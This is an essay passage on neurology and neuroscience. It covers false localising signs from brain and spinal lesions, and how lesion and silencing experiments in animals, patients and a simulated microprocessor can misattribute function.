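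*Kernohan-Woltman Notch Phenomenon* (Negrão, Silva and colleagues, 2025) presents even weaker evidence. Their patient, a 42-year-old woman with severe kidney disease, suddenly developed a left subdural haematoma, a wide left pupil and weakness on the left. When she left hospital, her strength was grade 3, enough to lift a limb against gravity but not against resistance. Doctors diagnosed her from her signs and a single CT scan, which showed that the brain was displaced but could not show damage within the right peduncle as MRI can. She had also lost the left half of her field of vision, which pressure on motor fibres cannot explain. A notch may well have caused her weakness, but something else on the right side of her brain had probably failed too.

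Cases like these affect how far to trust estimates of how often the notch is the cause. Tataranu cites an estimate that the notch explains about 98% of same-side weakness, and *Kernohan-Woltman notch phenomenon* (2022), a study of 12 patients at one hospital, also calls it the main cause. This is plausible, since swelling and bleeding are common and uncrossed tracts are rare. But if doctors diagnose a notch mainly because the weakness is on the unexpected side, the published total will include some patients whose weakness had another cause. Even a visible notch does not prove that it caused the weakness, because Kernohan and Woltman found notches in some patients who had shown no sign of damage to the tract.

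It is also unclear who is most at risk. In one set of 100 autopsies, the opening in the tentorium was between 24.5 and 39 millimetres wide. Murhega and colleagues speculate that a small opening makes a notch more likely, but Tataranu considers a patient's wide opening, 33 millimetres across, a predisposition. Both ideas are reasonable, because a narrow opening would leave the peduncle less room before it met the edge, while a wide one might let more of the brain through. Choosing between them would require measurements from patients with similar masses, some with a notch and some without, which neither report has.

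A mistake about the side can do serious harm. Murhega and colleagues recount a case, published by Wolf and colleagues in 1995, of a patient with weakness on the left after a blow to the head. A scan showed a subdural haematoma, also on the left. The surgeons trusted the usual rule so firmly that they assumed the scan's left and right labels were wrong. They opened the right side of the skull and found no haematoma. A second scan confirmed that the blood was on the left.

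### Signs in the face

The fifth cranial nerve, or trigeminal, carries feeling from the face and controls the chewing muscles. The seventh, or facial, controls the muscles of expression. Distant masses and raised pressure can disable either nerve, causing facial numbness if the fifth is affected or drooping if the seventh is. Masses below the tentorium can also make these nerves overactive, causing stabbing pain or spasms on one side of the face. Larner describes two patients with facial numbness on the side opposite a tumour. After surgeons removed the tumour, the numbness turned into stabbing pain. Larner interprets the pain as a milder disturbance than the numbness, which would mean the nerve had partly recovered.

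One case helps separate the effects of pressure and displacement. *False Localizing Trigeminal V2 Sensory Loss in Vestibular Schwannoma* (Feria, Akinduro and colleagues, 2020) describes a 32-year-old woman with a tumour nearly five centimetres across on the left side of the brain stem. Her right cheek was so numb that she bit it without noticing until her mouth bled. The tumour had blocked the flow of cerebrospinal fluid and pushed the brain stem to the right. Surgeons put in a shunt to lower the pressure. Her headaches stopped and the position of her tongue improved, but the cheek stayed numb. Soon afterwards, they removed most of the tumour. The brain stem moved back towards its normal position, and feeling in the cheek returned almost to normal.

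Feria and colleagues conclude that displacement was the more likely cause of the numbness. The order of events supports them, although the two operations were close together, and a nerve slow to recover from high pressure could have produced the same result. If they are right, their explanation does not apply to patients with idiopathic intracranial hypertension, some of whom also have fifth or seventh nerve signs, so the same sign may have a different cause in those patients.

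### What is false about a false localising sign

Larner insists that the signs are "in no way 'false'", and the patients with damaged nerves and tracts support this. To locate a disease from a sign, a neurologist first infers which structure is impaired and then infers that the disease lies in or beside it. In the woman with the frontal tumour, the right sixth nerve really had stopped working. In the man treated by Lin and colleagues, the left corticospinal tract was damaged above the crossing, as weakness and brisk reflexes on the right would suggest. Looking for the haematoma there would have been the mistake. Larner suggests "distant signs" or "remote signs" as alternatives, but notes that the old name is firmly established in teaching.

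Whether a sign misleads can also depend on what the doctor is looking for. In the days after the injury, weakness on the man's right side would have led a surgeon to look for blood on the wrong side of the head. Two years later the blood had gone, and the same weakness accurately indicated its cause, the remaining lesion in the left peduncle.

Neurologists sometimes use the term more loosely, when the structure they first suspect is working normally. In internuclear ophthalmoplegia, one eye fails to turn towards the nose when the patient looks to the side. This usually means damage to the medial longitudinal fasciculus, a brain stem tract that coordinates the two eyes. Myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerve to muscle, can produce the same abnormal movement while the tract is intact. A neurologist who then suspects the tract is wrong about which structure is impaired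 as well as where the disease is.

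## False levels in the spinal cord and how misleading signs are recognised

Disease of the spine can also produce signs in the wrong place, usually at the wrong height rather than on the wrong side. The spinal cord's segments are numbered from the top: C1 to C8 in the neck, T1 to T12 behind the chest, then the lumbar and sacral segments. Each segment gives off a pair of nerve roots, which serve particular muscles and a particular strip of skin, such as the small muscles of the hand for C8 and T1 and the skin around the navel for T10. If a patient's hand muscles have wasted, a neurologist suspects disease near C8 or T1. If the patient has lost feeling from the navel down (a sensory level at T10), the neurologist looks at the cord behind the chest.

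A small discrepancy between the level of a cord lesion and the level where numbness begins is normal. Fibres for pain and temperature enter the cord on one side, cross to the other, and travel up to the brain in the spinothalamic tract, which they join two or three segments above where they entered. A lesion of this tract at T4 misses the fibres that enter at T5, because they join the tract higher up, so the numbness begins at about T6 or T7. Anatomists have disagreed about whether the fibres cross obliquely or first spread up and down the near side and then cross horizontally. NEJM Clinician describes the second view as generally accepted. Neurologists allow for the offset whichever view is right.

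Much larger gaps also occur. Jamieson, Teasdale and Willison (1996), in *False localising signs in the spinal cord*, describe a patient whose sensory level was 11 segments below the compression, and cite others with gaps of seven and nine. They note that fibre crossing can explain only the first few segments of such a gap.

### Signs far below the lesion

Pressure near the top of the spinal cord can waste the hands, as Oppenheim described in 1913. Estimates of how often this happens vary widely. According to Goodridge, Feasby and colleagues (1987), in *Hand Wasting Due to Mid-Cervical Spinal Cord Compression*, Taylor and Byrnes found wasted hand and forearm muscles in half of 53 patients with compression at the foramen magnum or high in the neck. Yasuoka and colleagues found wasted hands in only 17% of patients with benign tumours at the foramen magnum. The first figure may be too high, since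 41 of the 53 cases came from published reports, and doctors are more likely to publish a case with a striking sign.

Goodridge and colleagues' own three patients had compression in the middle of the neck, at C5 or between the C5 and C6 vertebrae, but their wasting was worst in the muscles served by C8 and T1. A trapped nerve in the arm can look similar, so the team tested the sensory nerves of the little finger. These nerves still respond normally when the damage is in the cord or in the root close to it, because their fibres remain attached to cell bodies just outside the cord. The response was normal in two of the women and slightly reduced in the third.

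A slipped disc between C3 and C4 tends to affect feeling in the hands. *Midcervical central cord syndrome* (Nakajima and Hirayama, 1995) describes eight such patients, who had numb fingertips and palms, clumsy hands, and a feeling of tightness around the middle of the chest. Taken alone, the hand symptoms would suggest a problem in the lower neck, and the tightness would suggest one in the thoracic cord.

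At the top of the neck, the misleading pattern may be the usual one. Murahashi, Takebayashi and colleagues (2016), in *Clinical Presentation of Cervical Myelopathy at C1–2 Level*, reviewed 24 patients whose cords were compressed between the first two vertebrae. Compression there should affect feeling from the neck down, but only four patients had this pattern. Fourteen had lost feeling only in the arms, and ten had weakness only in the arms, typically four or five segments below the compression. All 24 had undergone surgery, so patients with milder compression might show a different mix of signs.

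A sensory level on the trunk is the most misleading of these signs, because it can direct attention away from the neck. *Painless compressive cervical myelopathy with false localizing sensory findings* (Simmons, Biller and colleagues, 1986) describes five patients with clear thoracic levels and compression in the neck, none of whom had pain to indicate the site. *Thoracic sensory level as a false localizing sign in cervical spinal cord* (2013) describes 12 patients, found in ten years of records from two medical centres, with weak legs, a thoracic level and a normal MRI scan of the thoracic cord. The lesion was in the neck or the brain, and the neck lesions were 6 to 11 segments above the sensory level.

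A false level seems to be rare. Houten and Pasternack (2019), in *Cervical Myelopathy Presenting without Symptoms in the Upper Extremities*, searched the records of 982 patients who had surgery for cord compression in the neck. Twelve had no arm symptoms, and four of those had a mid-thoracic level. The true number with a false level is probably higher, because the search left out anyone with arm symptoms.

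### Arteries, veins and mechanical stress

Larner sets out arterial, venous and mechanical explanations and finds none of them compelling, partly because so few patients have come to post-mortem.

The arterial explanation is that a mass in the neck may squeeze the anterior spinal artery, which runs down a groove in the front of the cord, and leave parts of the cord further down with too little blood. In *Clinical features of the localized girdle sensation of mid-trunk (false localizing sign)*, Ochiai, Yamakawa and colleagues (2002) looked for evidence of this in ten patients with cord compression in the neck. Five of the ten had a vague or burning sensation around the trunk, spanning three or four dermatomes between T3 and T11. Neither the cause nor the level of the compression predicted who had it. But on MRI, the cords of these five were markedly compressed at the middle of the front surface,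 as if the mass had entered the groove.

That is where the artery runs, and Ochiai and colleagues suggested that, besides possible damage from the compression itself, the thoracic cord might be short of blood because it lies at the edge of the artery's territory. The scans showed the cord's shape but not its blood flow, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations. Murahashi and colleagues found no link between the site of compression and whether patients had arm signs alone or signs throughout the body. This is only weak evidence against Ochiai and colleagues' suggestion, because very few patients had lost feeling throughout the body and the study recorded only whether the compression was central or to one side.

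Goodridge and colleagues object to the arterial explanation. Closing the artery would take a pressure above 50 millimetres of mercury, and large branches join it in the lower neck and could supply blood from below. The artery also serves both sides of the cord, yet many patients have signs on only one side. Larner adds that blood in this artery may flow upwards, in which case a blockage in the neck would not deprive the segments below of blood.

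A disc can close the artery. In *Anterior Spinal Artery Syndrome in a Patient with Cervical Spondylosis*, CT angiography of a 31-year-old man showed it blocked between C4 and C5. However, the MRI abnormality in his cord extended only from C3 to C5, so the case is not evidence that such a blockage causes damage many segments away. Unusual anatomy may matter in some patients. Rousseff and Tzvetanov (2006) report a post-mortem on a patient with a false level, in whom the main artery to the lower cord joined unusually low and the vessels that normally compensate at T7 and T8 were missing.

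Veins are easier to close because the blood in them is at low pressure. Goodridge and colleagues describe work by Taylor and Byrnes, who found that blood from the grey matter of the neck drains upwards from T1 to C2, and that the two sides drain partly separately. Taylor and Byrnes then placed small objects high in the necks of rhesus monkeys, where the objects absorbed water and swelled. The veins below became blocked, and the grey matter showed bleeding and signs of oxygen shortage. The damage was worst in the lower neck, which contains the nerve cells that drive the hand muscles. These findings would explain why the hands waste first and why one hand can waste alone.

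Electrical recordings from patients fit the same pattern. *Hand wasting in spondylotic high cord compression* (1981) reports two patients whose muscles were worst affected at C8 and T1, moderately affected at C7 and relatively normal at C5 and C6. But blocking a vein does not always cause signs. In *Acute occlusion of the posterior spinal vein*, Doppman, Girton and Popovsky (1979) blocked that vein with silicone in seven monkeys and removed part of it in an eighth. None developed a neurological deficit, and blood drained through the veins at the front instead. A growing mass might close both routes, so the experiment counts against only the simplest form of the venous explanation.

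The venous evidence is also mostly about hands. Jamieson and colleagues think congested veins best explain their patient's 11-segment gap too, citing electrical signs that nerve cells far below the compression had died. But the drainage that Taylor and Byrnes traced goes no lower than T1, so their results don't explain a sensory level on the trunk.

There are two mechanical explanations. Ligaments anchor the cord at its sides, so a mass pressing on one part may strain another. The mass may instead damage only some of the fibres passing through the neck. Fibres from different parts of the body lie in layers within each tract, so partial damage could spare those from the arms while interrupting those from the trunk and legs. Partial damage could also account for some patients whom the other explanations do not fit. Four of the 12 patients in *Thoracic sensory level as a false localizing sign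 in cervical spinal cord* had no compression but had demyelinating lesions, in which nerve fibres lose their insulation.

The cause therefore remains unsettled, and there may well be more than one. The venous explanation has the best evidence for wasted hands. Partial damage to the tracts seems more likely for many sensory levels on the trunk, though the evidence is mostly indirect. If both are right, a wasted hand correctly indicates damaged nerve cells at C8 and T1, although the cause of the damage is elsewhere, whereas a false level at T8 may occur when the cord at T8 is healthy.

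### An L5 root compressed at L2/3

The spinal cord ends near the top of the lower back. Below that, the nerve roots run down through a sac of fluid to their exits from the spine, so the L5 root passes several higher vertebrae. De Santos and Leach (2026), in *False Localizing Signs in High Lumbar Stenosis*, report a 55-year-old man with back pain, difficulty walking and a right foot drop that had worsened over six months. He could barely move his big toe upwards (grade 1 out of 5), and feeling was reduced in the skin served by L5. Compression of this root usually occurs between the fourth and fifth lumbar vertebrae. MRI showed no compression there, but the canal was narrow at L2/3.

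Some examination findings already suggested the higher level. Stretching the femoral nerve, which comes from the upper lumbar roots, was painful on both sides, while the straight leg raise, which often hurts when the L5 root is compressed, was not. A brain scan was normal. Electrical tests then showed long-standing damage in three muscles that L5 supplies through three different nerves, so a lesion of a single leg nerve was unlikely. The sensory nerves responded normally, so the lesion had to be close to the cord, in the root, but the tests could not show where along it.

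Surgeons widened the canal at L2/3 to help him walk, having warned him that the foot might not improve. Its strength was 5 out of 5 in the recovery room, and the improvement lasted through a year of follow-up. De Santos and Leach think the L5 root was vulnerable because it lies near the edge of the bundle at that level. This is plausible, but they did not see the root being compressed, and other roots pass through the same narrow space. The recovery is much stronger evidence that the narrowing caused the foot drop than that the root's position made it vulnerable.

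### How doctors find out that a sign misleads

Larner, citing Collier, notes that before brain scans existed, surgeons sometimes operated on the wrong side because of a false localising sign. Scans have made this less likely, but doctors usually look first at the place the sign indicates. Rousseff and Tzvetanov's three patients all had normal scans at the suspected level, and doctors found the compression, which was higher up, only after a significant delay.

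Timing is the weakest check for misleading signs, and for spinal signs it is close to useless. If earlier diagnosis was making false localising signs rarer, as Collier thought, they must tend to appear late, so a new sixth nerve palsy in someone with a long-standing tumour is suspect. But early signs can mislead too. Sonstein (1996), in *False Localizing Signs in Upper Cervical Spinal-Cord Compression*, reviewed 11 patients with compression above C4, in whom numb, wasted hands usually came before stiffness or trouble walking. Their first diagnoses included shoulder problems, a viral illness and disease lower in the neck.

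Headache and swelling of the optic nerve at the back of the eye suggest raised pressure inside the skull, and Gassel found false localising signs more often in patients with raised pressure. These two findings are therefore a good reason not to trust a sixth nerve palsy as a guide to location, but they don't prove that the palsy is misleading or show where the disease is. Raised pressure can also be present without visible swelling of the optic nerve. Larner notes that a high protein level in the cerebrospinal fluid can cause the swelling and prompt a search for a brain tumour that does not exist. Checking for raised pressure doesn't help with most spinal signs, because the pressure inside the skull is normal in those cases.

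Scanning beyond the suspected level is the strongest check before treatment. It found the lesion in all 12 patients with false thoracic levels, although that study selected people whose lesions were eventually found. A normal scan at the expected place is fairly good evidence that the cause is elsewhere. Finding an abnormality elsewhere is weaker evidence that it is the cause, because many people have worn discs and narrow canals that do them no harm. Kovalová, Bednařík and colleagues (2015), in *Asymptomatic Spondylotic Cervical Cord Compression*, point out that the cord tolerates compression rather well. Ten of the 12 patients without arm symptoms in Houten and Pasternack's study had a history of worn lumbar spines, which doctors could easily have blamed for their weak legs.

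Doctors can also make the opposite mistake. *Paraplegia caused by a thoracic angiolipoma obscured by cord injury* describes a patient with an old neck injury, weak legs and a sensory level at T12. The doctors attributed the weakness to the old injury and at first scanned only the neck. The tumour was in the thoracic spine, so this time the sensory level was a better guide. Scanning the whole cord protects against both mistakes, provided someone then checks whether the abnormality is severe enough to cause the sign.

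The best evidence that a sign was misleading is prompt recovery after surgeons relieve pressure somewhere else, as in the woman with the frontal tumour. The man with the foot drop is another strong example, because a weakness that had worsened for months is unlikely to vanish by coincidence within hours of surgery. Slow improvement is less convincing, particularly without untreated patients for comparison. Recovery also comes too late to help surgeons choose the operation.

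Failure to recover is harder to interpret. Among Murahashi and colleagues' patients, 10 of the 18 with weakness had not regained full strength at an average of 21 months after surgery. One of Goodridge and colleagues' patients lost her neck and arm pain after surgeons removed the disc, but her hand was no stronger four years later. The disc may still have caused the wasting, since dead nerve cells in the cord do not grow back.

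## Brain experiments in which a lesion disturbs regions it did not touch

A neurologist usually knows the sign and looks for the disease. Neuroscientists who study lesions often work in the opposite direction. They know where the damage is, because they made it or can see it on a scan, and want to know what the damaged region normally does. If an animal fails at a task after losing a region, that region may have performed the task, or its loss may have stopped an intact region that the task depends on from working.

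The neuropathologist Constantin von Monakow called this remote loss of function diaschisis. *One hundred years of neuropsychology* (Frisch and Métraux, 2025) describes how he distinguished symptoms from functions. If a stroke leaves a patient struggling to name objects, the damaged area did not necessarily do the naming, because the areas responsible may be intact but disconnected from one another.

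The best-known example is crossed cerebellar diaschisis. Each cerebral hemisphere sends signals to the pons, and fibres from there cross to the opposite half of the cerebellum. After a stroke in the left hemisphere, scans often show lower blood flow and energy use in the right half of the cerebellum, even though the stroke did not reach it. It is hard to tell how much this adds to the patient's difficulties, because that half of the cerebellum helps control the right side of the body, which the stroke itself often weakens.

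A region that loses an input may become less active, but *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* points out that it may become overactive if the damaged area normally inhibited it. Either way, the effects of diaschisis tend to fade, so a deficit that shrinks while the lesion stays the same size may have come from a disturbance elsewhere.

### Silencing a region and destroying it

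Animals often improve after a lesion, and neuroscientists have usually attributed this to relearning. Many therefore prefer to silence a region for minutes or hours, with a drug or with light, so that the animal has no time to find another way to do the task. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015), in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, tested whether temporary silencing identifies a region's function more accurately than a permanent lesion does. They chose two learned skills already known to survive permanent lesions of the regions they silenced.

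The first skill was pressing a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, which rats learned to do for water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. In earlier experiments, rats without motor cortex had still performed the sequence. Otchy and colleagues injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, into the motor cortex of five trained rats. The rats got the timing right much less often and their paw movements became disordered, although the drug probably reached less tissue than the earlier lesions had removed. A low dose of muscimol disrupted one rat's performance, but ten days after the team destroyed its motor cortex, it pressed the lever as well as ever. In five other rats, activating motor cortex neurons with light also disrupted the sequence, even though the light was too weak to make a resting rat move.

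The second skill was the courtship song of the zebra finch. A region called HVC is thought to generate the song's timing, and a neighbouring region, Nif, sends it excitatory signals. Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds. When the birds first sang again, two days later, their songs were much the same as before. In five other birds, the team silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds, or of adults that have lost HVC. Injecting the same dose slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

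Otchy and colleagues suspected that HVC could not work properly when it suddenly lost its input from Nif. To test this, they recorded from HVC in 11 birds while destroying Nif on the same side with an electric current. The main analysis covers the four birds in which the current destroyed more than 80% of Nif. Background activity in HVC dropped at once, then recovered nearly two-thirds of the loss in about 3.4 hours. The birds started singing again after a little over an hour, and some of their first songs were unrecognisable. By the second day the songs were back to normal. By the third, HVC's activity during song differed from the original pattern by no more than recordings normally drift over a few days.

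Across all 11 birds, the more of Nif the current had destroyed, the less HVC's activity resembled its earlier pattern (a correlation of −0.91). This is evidence against the possibility that the current disturbed HVC directly.

Practice could also explain the recovery, since the four birds sang throughout it, but the birds with lesions on both sides had not sung at all before their songs came back nearly intact. A simulation suggested how HVC could recover without practice. It contained 1,200 model neurons in 80 groups, each group setting off the next. Without input from Nif, many neurons failed to fire, and the activity slowed or died out partway along the chain. Real birds also sang more slowly and broke off more songs just after the lesion. When each model neuron adjusted its own excitability to restore its usual firing rate, the activity reached the end of the chain again. Otchy and colleagues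 accept that other mechanisms could have produced the same recovery.

For the birds, this is good evidence that silencing Nif spoils the song by disturbing HVC, though it rests on recordings from only four animals. The evidence for the rats is weaker, because nobody recorded from the circuits that receive signals from motor cortex, and nobody knows which circuits produce the skill. In *Holistic Motor Control of Zebra Finch Song Syllable Sequences*, however, suddenly disturbing Nif's signals with 200-millisecond pulses of light on the endings of its fibres in HVC made no measurable difference to the songs of four birds. Perhaps the pulses were too short, or changed HVC's activity too little.

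Experimenters could easily miss effects like those in HVC. Watkins de Jong (2023) notes that studies using light to control neurons often record no neural activity, and that the rest seldom record beyond the illuminated site.

### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues proposed a distinction, already used in genetics and molecular biology, between instructive and permissive roles. A region is instructive for a behaviour if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. It is permissive if the behaviour fails when the region is suddenly silenced, even though the region supplies nothing essential to the computation. On this account, Nif is permissive for an adult finch's song, and motor cortex is permissive for a rat's practised lever sequence. Both seem to be instructive during learning, since young finches need Nif to learn a song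 by imitation and rats need motor cortex to learn the sequence.

Recovery after a permanent lesion does not prove that a region was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) warn in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that other circuits may take over from a region that was instructive. Recovery can also follow damage within HVC, a region that few people would say merely permits song. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes finches whose songs were badly disrupted for 30 to 90 days after experimenters permanently muted many of the inhibitory neurons in HVC. The songs then returned almost to the original, although some of the activity in HVC was still abnormal.

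In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity*, Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment to separate the two roles in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that had learned to report faint visual patterns. Destroying V1 in seven mice made them worse at the task, but they recovered much of their sensitivity within about a week, which left the role of V1 unclear. The lesions had also killed many cells in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, so even the lasting part of the deficit might not have come from the loss of V1.

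The team then used light to silence V1 in 13 other mice, in three stages:

- In the first stage, the light came on in about a third of trials, and the mice did much worse in those trials.
- In the second, it stayed on throughout each session, which lasted about an hour, for six days. By the first full day, the mice's sensitivity was no longer significantly different from what it had been with V1 active.
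- In the third, the light again came on in only a third of trials.

In the third stage, occasional silencing of V1 brought the deficit back on the first full day, and by the end of the stage it was as large as it had been originally. Occasional silencing should have had no effect if V1 was permissive and the mice had recovered because another region had adjusted to its absence, or if they had switched to other circuits for good. Quintana and colleagues concluded that V1 is instructive and that mice use it by default, falling back on other regions when it is silent for long periods.

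One objection is that V1 worked normally between sessions, so any adjustment in other regions could have worn off overnight. In that case the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly, but they did about as well in the first fifth of a session as at the end of the previous one. This answers the objection reasonably well, although 13 mice may be too few to reveal a small difference. Continuous light also reduced V1's activity by only about 76%, so the mice could have learned to use what was left. V1 would still be instructive, but there would be less reason to think that other regions had taken over. This is less likely because the mice with no V1 at all also recovered.

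A region's apparent role can also depend on which of its cells the experimenter silences. Denny, Lebois and Ramirez (2017), in *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain*, discuss the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's memory system. Silencing the whole region often stops animals from forming a memory but not from recalling one. Yet silencing only the 6% to 9% of its cells that were active during learning impairs recall. Denny and colleagues suggest asking under what conditions a region is necessary, rather than just whether it is.

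In the 1920s, Kurt Goldstein, a neurologist influenced by von Monakow, made a similar point about patients. According to Frisch and Métraux, he filmed a man with a cerebellar lesion pointing repeatedly at the same spot with his eyes closed. The man's right hand drifted to the right, but drifted to the left when he raised his left arm at the same time.

### Regions that cover for each other

Diaschisis can make a region look more important than it is. Compensation has the opposite effect. Two regions that help to direct the eyes are the frontal eye field, on the surface of the frontal lobe, and the superior colliculus, on the back of the midbrain. In monkeys, the loss of either one disrupts eye movements only for a while, whereas the loss of both causes a lasting deficit. An experimenter who removed only the frontal eye field and waited a few weeks might decide that it had little to do with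 eye movements. Bell and Bultitude (2018), in *Methods matter*, raise a similar concern about patients, whom researchers may not test until weeks or years after the injury, when compensation could hide what the damaged area used to do. (Language models can compensate for an ablation too, an effect called self-repair.)

A deficit soon after a lesion may reflect disturbance elsewhere in the brain, and good performance later may reflect compensation, so no single time for testing avoids both problems. Temporary and permanent lesions can even have opposite effects. Bell and Bultitude cite work in which patients with permanent damage to the frontal eye field were worse at holding back unwanted eye movements, while people got better at it when experimenters briefly disrupted the same area with magnetic pulses.

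Many neuroscientists trust inferences from a double dissociation more than those from a single deficit. In a double dissociation, for example, a lesion of region *a* disrupts speech but not vision, and a lesion of region *b* disrupts vision but not speech. This pattern rules out the explanation that one task suffers more from any damage because it is harder. It suggests that the two functions are separate and that each belongs to the region whose loss disrupts it.

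In *On imputing function to structure from the behavioural effects of brain lesions*, Young, Hilgetag and Scannell (2000) simulated damage to a network based on the known connections between the thalamus and the cortex. They tracked how the drop in activity spread through the network, then applied each of the usual rules for inferring function from lesions. All of the rules, including double dissociation, readily assigned functions to the wrong structures. The simulation shows that these rules can fail in a network wired like a brain, but not how often they fail in real experiments.

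*Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* (Zavaglia, Forkert and colleagues, 2016) discusses the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion partly repairs the harm done by the first. An animal that has lost the visual cortex on one side can regain some vision when it also loses the superior colliculus on the other side. One explanation is that the removed colliculus had been suppressing its partner, which could guide vision once the suppression stopped. Inferring the removed colliculus's function directly from the effect of its loss would lead to the less plausible conclusion that its function was to prevent sight.

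Zavaglia and colleagues argue that, strictly, only tests of every combination of intact and damaged regions can show what each region contributes. They summarise such tests with the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit among players who cooperate. If v(S) is the performance when only the regions in the set S are intact, then adding region *i* changes performance by

v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

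The Shapley value of *i* is the average of this change over every order in which the regions could be restored to a brain that had lost them all. Suppose either of two regions is enough for perfect performance, scored as 1, and losing both reduces the score to 0. Whichever region is restored first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. If we removed one region at a time instead, we would assign both a value of 0.

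The difficulty is that the number of combinations of damaged and intact regions doubles with each extra region. Zavaglia and colleagues divided each hemisphere into eight regions, which gives 256 combinations, but their 148 stroke patients had only 77 patterns of damage on the left and 72 on the right. They used a statistical model to predict the scores for all 256 combinations on each side, so the results depend partly on patterns of damage that no patient had.

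### Lesions in a microprocessor

Nobody has a complete design of the brain to check conclusions against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers had reconstructed its wiring so exactly that a simulation of the chip could run the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

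Jonas and Kording damaged each of the chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three games still got as far as drawing its first picture. The damage made no difference for 1,565 transistors, stopped all three games for 1,560, stopped two for 200 and stopped only one for 186. (These published counts total 3,511, one too many.) Transistors carry out small general operations, such as parts of an addition, and a game fails if it happens to need one of those operations while starting up. Someone who didn't know this might have called the transistors that stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

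The one game could not start with any of those 186 transistors damaged, so the lesions did reveal a real dependence. But it would be wrong to describe a transistor's function by the only game that failed, because a fourth game might have failed too if it had been tested. Jonas and Kording think lesions would be more informative if the chip could be made to repeat a single operation. They add that it is extremely difficult to find a behaviour that requires only one aspect of the brain.

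The comparison with brains is limited, partly because a single transistor is a much smaller fraction of a chip than a typical experimental lesion is of a brain. Jonas and Kording allow that removing a whole graphics chip might roughly reveal its function. Their "lesion" also forced the transistor to stay on instead of removing it, so some games may have failed because the stuck transistor sent wrong signals to working parts of the chip, rather than because they needed its normal function.

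### How arteries distort maps of function

Researchers who study patients cannot choose where the lesions are. They usually collect scans from many people with strokes, divide the brain into small cubes called voxels, and test each voxel separately to see whether damage there goes with a particular deficit. This method treats damage to each voxel as unrelated to damage to the others. But a stroke kills the tissue that a blocked artery supplied, so some areas tend to be damaged together whatever their functions.

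Suppose a function depends on all of area A and not on its neighbour B. Every stroke in the region destroys B, along with the front of A in half the patients and the back of A in the other half. Every patient with the deficit then has damage to B, but only half have damage to any given part of A, so the statistical test will wrongly favour B.

Mah, Husain and colleagues (2014), in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped*, measured the size of this error using scans of real lesions from 581 stroke patients. They simulated the deficits because the true location of a real function is unknown. They chose one voxel, assigned a deficit to every patient whose lesion included it, ran the standard test, and measured the distance from that voxel to the centre of the area the test identified. Across 90,469 voxels, the average error was 15.7 millimetres, enough to place a function in the wrong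 lobe. The errors followed the branching of the arteries, with many locations shifting towards the middle cerebral artery, which supplies much of the side of the brain.

Measuring error from the centre of an area is rather harsh here, because in these simulations the area always included the correct voxel. Mah and colleagues also ran a more realistic version, in which a deficit usually followed damage to at least a fifth of a Brodmann area, one of the standard divisions of the cortex. The average error was 15.9 millimetres from the centre and 15.2 from the most significant voxel, so the choice of measure explains little of the error.

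The same problem may explain a dispute over spatial neglect, in which patients ignore one side of space. Some studies had linked neglect to two areas, one in the frontal lobe and one in the parietal lobe, while another had linked it to the superior temporal gyrus, which lies between them. When Mah and colleagues simulated a deficit caused by damage to either the frontal or the parietal area, the standard test identified a region that lay mostly outside both and was centred in the superior temporal gyrus. The evidence for the temporal lobe could therefore have arisen even if the two-area account is right, though the simulation doesn't prove that it is.

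Studying more patients would not help, because their strokes would follow the same arteries. Mah and colleagues recommend methods that consider damage across the whole brain at once. In their simulation of neglect, one such method correctly identified both areas. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* later tested two methods that consider regions separately and two that consider them together on simulated deficits, and also found smaller errors with the latter. However, *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* explains that if two voxels are always damaged together, no analysis of the lesions can show which of them matters.

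Mah and colleagues go further and argue that real deficits could only make the errors larger than in their simulations. This seems too strong, because errors of location have a direction as well as a size and can partly cancel each other. Nachev (2014) makes a more convincing point in *The first step in modern lesion-deficit analysis*, a reply to a commentary on the study. He argues that the main reason to change methods is the complicated shape of the lesions, not the complexity of the brain's functions, so the problem affects even researchers looking for a single critical area.

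### What lesion evidence still establishes

Lesions are still useful because recordings and scans can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the task requires it. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* gives the example of H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus and the tissue around it. His case led researchers to infer that the hippocampus is crucial for forming memories. The paper also notes that studies of patients are not true experiments, since a person may have had small strokes or other problems before the lesion.

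Preserved behaviour is also informative, as it is in foot drop. The finches that sang normally without Nif are strong evidence that Nif stores nothing an adult needs for its song. A deficit supports the weaker conclusion that the behaviour depended on the region, or on something else the lesion disturbed, at the time and under the conditions of the test. Otchy and colleagues narrowed this down by recording from HVC, and Quintana and colleagues by changing how long the silencing lasted. Young and colleagues recovered reliable information about function from lesions in a simple simulated network, once they had defined "function" mathematically and taken the connections into account.

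Connections may also help explain why lesions in different places can cause the same symptom. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* notes that amnesia, for example, can follow damage outside the hippocampus. Researchers now compare such lesions with maps of the brain's connections to see whether they belong to a common network. Critics object that the method finds similar networks for very different disorders, perhaps because it mainly picks out the brain's most connected regions. Its defenders say the similarity is overstated.

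Lesion evidence can also guide treatment without settling what a region does. Before removing a tumour or the source of a patient's epilepsy, surgeons may stimulate a site on the cortex to disrupt it briefly. If the patient stops speaking, the surgeons can avoid cutting there. The stimulation might overstate the lasting harm, as muscimol did in the rats, but here overstating the harm is safer than understating it. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* warns that sparing the site does not guarantee that the patient will still be able to speak, because speech may also depend on other tissue that the surgeons remove.

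## How the clinician's mistake corresponds to the experimenter's

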